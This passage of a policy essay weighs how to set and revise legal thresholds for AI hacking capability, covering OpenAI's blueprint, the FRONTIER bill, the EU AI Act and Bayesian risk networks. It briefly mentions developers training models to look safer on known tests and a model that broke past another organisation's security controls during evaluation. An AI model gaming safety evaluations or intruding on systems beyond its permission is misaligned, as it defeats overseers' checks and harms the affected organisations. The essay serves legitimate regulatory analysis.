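OpenAI considers waiting the greater danger. Its head of global affairs called in September for mandatory safety requirements and urged Congress to act before it adjourned, while conceding that no first step would be perfect (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

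Delay does have a cost, because on AISI's faster estimate the best models' hacking horizon grows almost sixfold in a year.

Tom Uren (2026) gave the opposite advice in May, when the Trump administration was considering stricter oversight. He wanted it to watch and learn for a while before imposing strict and inflexible regulation. His advice and OpenAI's are compatible if the early rules are easy to change. Officials also can't learn much about unreleased models unless developers share information about them, so even a government that wants to watch first may need to require disclosure.

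How easily a rule can change depends on what it does. An agency can add a question to a reporting form, but once Congress has overridden state laws, only Congress can restore the states' power to enforce them. Khan warns that such structural choices are the hardest to revisit. OpenAI proposes that Congress override state laws "with this comprehensive federal framework in place", which could mean once the law has passed or once the testing works. Congress could avoid a gap in oversight by keeping state laws in force until CAISI publishes its methods.

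Revising binding rules also takes longer than OpenAI suggests. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency normally has to publish a proposed change, take comments and give reasons for its decision. Khan defends this process, because an agency that could rewrite its rules at will would be open to constant influence from the companies that know the technology best. The process also gives companies time to plan.

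Under OpenAI's proposal, a bad definition would do less harm because the duty on developers is mild. CAISI could test a model and recommend changes but couldn't block its release, and if CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. A definition that wrongly covered a harmless model would therefore do little more than delay its release. But a developer could also release a dangerous model against CAISI's advice, or before testing was finished. Khan points out that unfinished tests are most likely when CAISI is busiest, and suggests giving it a limited extension instead of letting the developer go ahead automatically.

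In the same month, Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. That would prevent more harm than OpenAI's plan, but it would require a much more exact definition of failure.

OpenAI can't put off definitions for long, because Lehane asks for regulation that is "capability-based" and proportionate to capabilities and risks. The company also wants clear rules for itself. While the Trump administration was still designing its testing framework, OpenAI complained that "an undefined federal process" would not produce a coherent safety regime.

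### Duties that produce measurements

Some of the missing measurements may never exist unless the law makes companies produce them. Suppose every large developer had to run the same five hacking tests, with the same tools and token budget, and report all the results within a month. This rule wouldn't define which models are dangerous, but an inspector could easily check whether a company had run the tests. After two years, officials would have comparable results for dozens of models. They could see which tests still distinguished between models, compare the results with reports of real attacks, and choose a threshold based on much better evidence.

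Khan's commentary supports much of this. She considers public reporting the part of the blueprint most ready to implement, because companies' frameworks, SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice already provide templates. The law would still have to specify what a report contains, how often companies file it and who receives it. Companies could remove secrets from the public version, but Khan would have them give a regulator the full text and let someone else settle disputes over the removals.

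A duty to manage a risk is different from a duty to report a measurement. If a law tells a company to manage severe cyber risk without defining it, the company has to choose a definition and has an incentive to choose one that its next model won't meet. OpenAI's blueprint and the state laws both leave that choice to the company. The yearly audits in the blueprint would check only whether the company had followed its own framework.

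Under the FRONTIER bill, licensed verifiers would fix this for the largest companies by assessing the companies' actual safety practices every six months. Other large developers would need only a compliance audit. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation compares this to checking that a student has written a complete essay on the right topic, which is much less work than judging the argument.

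The developer would choose its verifier, though. King expects competition to reward good verifiers, because no developer wants one with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But developers may value leniency just as much. The Commerce Department could revoke a careless verifier's licence, but only if it noticed the poor work.

Khan asks why the government should rely on private assessors at all. It uses them for cloud services because there are too many services for officials to assess, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers might start sooner and wouldn't depend on developers for money. However, the government would have to compete with those developers to hire them, and many would come from the companies they were going to test. Khan therefore wants rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods for people who move between government and developers.

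Even if the tests were well chosen, developers who knew which ones counted could train their models to look safer on them. Results from dozens of models would also not establish what level of capability is too high, because they would only measure how capable each model is.

### Rules about size, acts and harm

A legislature can avoid defining hacking ability by attaching duties to something easier to observe, such as a company's resources. Lehane wants frontier safety requirements to apply to a handful of well-resourced laboratories. Revenue and spending appear in a company's accounts, so officials could check them and companies would know in advance whether they were covered. But the rule would treat all of a laboratory's models alike, however well they could hack.

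King would extend the FRONTIER bill's top tier to any company that exceeds either the revenue limit or the spending limit. This would cover a laboratory that spent more than $10 billion before its first sale, but not a small company that trained a downloadable model to hack.

Rules about acts address the harm more directly. Laws against hacking already forbid people to break into computers, however skilled they are. Lehane proposes a similar rule for AI developers. They would have to notify another organisation promptly in writing if, during development or evaluation, a model got past that organisation's security controls without permission and materially accessed, changed or destroyed its protected systems or confidential data. This rule would have covered the Hugging Face break-in regardless of the models' test scores. People could dispute what counts as "materially", but investigators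 can usually establish what a model did more easily than evaluators can predict what it could do.

However, the duty would begin only after a break-in. It would not apply to a criminal using a released model, or to an unreleased model that could cripple a power grid but had never attacked one.

Liability for harm can also work without a definition of capability, but it requires a standard of care. OpenAI's blueprint opposes blanket exemptions from liability for severe harms. Khan calls this a stance rather than a standard, because it doesn't settle how careful a developer has to be, or whether following the federal framework would be enough. The threat of damages could make companies more cautious before release, but compensation can't undo a catastrophe, and the losses might exceed what the company could pay.

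None of these rules would help an official decide which unreleased model to examine first. A law that singles out models before they cause harm must use some measure of capability, and someone has to keep that measure up to date.

### How officials can revise a threshold

A legislature can let another body revise the definition. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can change the compute threshold or add benchmarks by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, a period they can extend by another three. On AISI's faster estimate, the best models' hacking horizon would more than double in six months, but this process is still much quicker than passing a new law.

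Under EU law, the Commission can use a delegated act to change only the non-essential parts of a statute. The AI Act's strictest class is for models with high-impact capabilities in general, so a company might challenge a delegated act that based classification on hacking ability alone.

The FRONTIER bill would let an official raise the 10^26 compute threshold but not lower it. King objects that more efficient training may call for a lower threshold, so he would allow changes in both directions. He would also cover any model that scored high enough on one of several benchmarks, which the Commerce Department would choose and update. These could include a hacking benchmark. Developers would then have a strong interest in which benchmarks the department chose.

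A relative threshold, like the one in the AI Act, moves without anyone revising it, but older models drop out of its scope while they are still dangerous. For example, a rule that covers every model within ten points of the top score on a hacking test would cover a model that scores 55% when the top score is 60%, but not once the top score reaches 80%.

Officials could instead compare every new model with a fixed reference, such as the version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested in April 2026. Jackson and colleagues prefer comparisons with people or tools that don't use AI. A fixed reference keeps dangerous models covered, but the number of covered models grows every year. If the reference is a model, its developer has to keep it available for future tests.

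Officials can keep the threshold in place while regularly replacing the test's tasks, as OpenAI did with ExploitBench. To find the equivalent score on the new test, they can run the same model on both. If the legal threshold is 50% on the old test, and a model that scores 50% on it scores 20% on the new one, the new threshold should be about 20%.

This works only if both tests measure much the same skill and the new one isn't too hard for the model that links them. GPT-5.6 Sol came close to completing The Last Ones on average, but failed every attempt at Zero Energy. If officials had set a threshold at its score on The Last Ones and carried it over to Zero Energy, the new threshold would have been zero, and every model would have met it. Officials would need several linking models of different strengths, including some that succeed at least occasionally on both tests.

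Review dates prevent officials from forgetting a threshold. But the yearly review in SB 53 produces only recommendations, and the legislature has to pass a bill to change anything. A stricter law could make a threshold expire unless officials renewed it. That would force a decision, but if they missed the date, there would be no threshold. A fixed date may also come too late, so a law could require a review once, for example, three developers had models above the threshold.

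An expert body can designate individual models. On one reading of the June order, the NSA's director has this role in the United States. Under the AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model that may pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can then put it in the strictest class. After six months the company can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

Experts can use evidence that a formula leaves out, as METR did when its time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol proved unreliable. But companies can't predict expert judgments from a published score, which again raises the problem of fair notice. Publishing the reasons for each decision and allowing appeals helps, because other developers then get some guidance from each case.

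Legislators also disagree about who should decide. Fidler and Kristoffersen describe an AI Kill Switch Act that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security slow or halt frontier models, and a bill by Senator John Kennedy that would give such power to private actors.

### Thresholds on risk

A regulator could also base the threshold on risk instead of capability, and estimate that risk with the Bayesian networks that Jackson and colleagues proposed in January 2026. In such a network, arrows show which variables affect which others, and a table for each variable gives the probability of each outcome for every combination of causes. The probabilities come from hacking tests, reports on real attacks and structured interviews with experts.

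A network with three nodes and invented figures shows how this works. The first node is whether a model can take over a hospital's network by itself. After testing the model, officials think there is an 80% chance that it can. The second node is whether hospitals' defences are weak, which officials think is 50% likely. The third is whether attackers carry out a serious attack on a hospital with the model's help within a year, and its probability depends on the other two:

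| | Weak defences | Strong defences |
|---|---|---|
| Model can do it alone | 20% | 5% |
| Model cannot | 4% | 1% |

The bottom row isn't zero because a model that can't finish an attack alone may still help a skilled attacker. With weak and strong defences equally likely, the chance of a serious attack is 12.5% if the model can do it alone and 2.5% if it can't. Officials weight these figures by how likely they think each case is:

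0.8 × 12.5% + 0.2 × 2.5% = 10.5%

A law that restricts models with a risk above 10% would restrict this one. Suppose hospitals then install updates, and the chance that their defences are weak falls to 20%. The risk drops to 6.7% and the restriction no longer applies, although nobody has retrained or retested the model. The last column below shows how sure officials would have to be that a model can attack alone for its risk to reach 10%.

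| Chance that defences are weak | Risk from this model | Certainty about capability at which risk reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.7% | None: the risk is 8% even if officials are certain |
| 50% | 10.5% | 75% |
| 80% | 14.3% | 49% |

The limit on risk stays at 10%, but the evidence of capability needed to reach it changes with the defences. The risk also depends on attackers' access to the model. If limiting the model to vetted customers halved every probability in the first table, the original risk of 10.5% would fall to about 5.3%.

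Officials can also reason backwards from an attack. If attackers carried out a serious attack with the model's help, the probability that defences were weak would rise from 50% to 80%, and the probability that the model could attack alone would rise from 80% to about 95%.

Jackson and colleagues apply the idea to phishing, with nodes such as how convincing the messages are, who is sending them and how well defenders detect them. They cite a study in which fully automated phishing had a click rate of 54%, about the same as human experts, compared with 12% for traditional attacks. In the same study, an AI model detected 97% of phishing messages without false alarms. A regulator who considered only the click rate would overestimate the danger wherever people used such a detector.

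The main weakness is that many of the probabilities are guesses. In the hospital example, changing the 20% in the first table to 18% lowers the risk from 10.5% to 9.7%, so whether the restriction applied would depend on a small disagreement between experts. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks is scarce, that experts often disagree, and that industry reports may overstate threats to increase demand for products. Researchers have used Bayesian networks for other rare events, such as ship collisions, but AI models change far faster than ships and sea routes, so someone would have to keep revising the nodes and arrows as well as the probabilities.

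It is also hard to know whether a network is right. Jackson and colleagues suggest giving it the information available before a real campaign, such as the Chinese spying operation of 2025, and checking whether it would have predicted the attack. With so few known campaigns, a network could pass this check by luck.

A legal duty tied directly to the network's output would give companies poor notice. A developer can't control when hospitals update their software, and two identical models could face different restrictions because they were released in different months. A regulator could instead use the network to review a capability threshold once a year and publish a fixed score for companies to plan around. Choosing 10% would still be a political decision. Jackson and colleagues call it a societal question, and point out that the people exposed to these attacks have little ability to make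 their objections heard.
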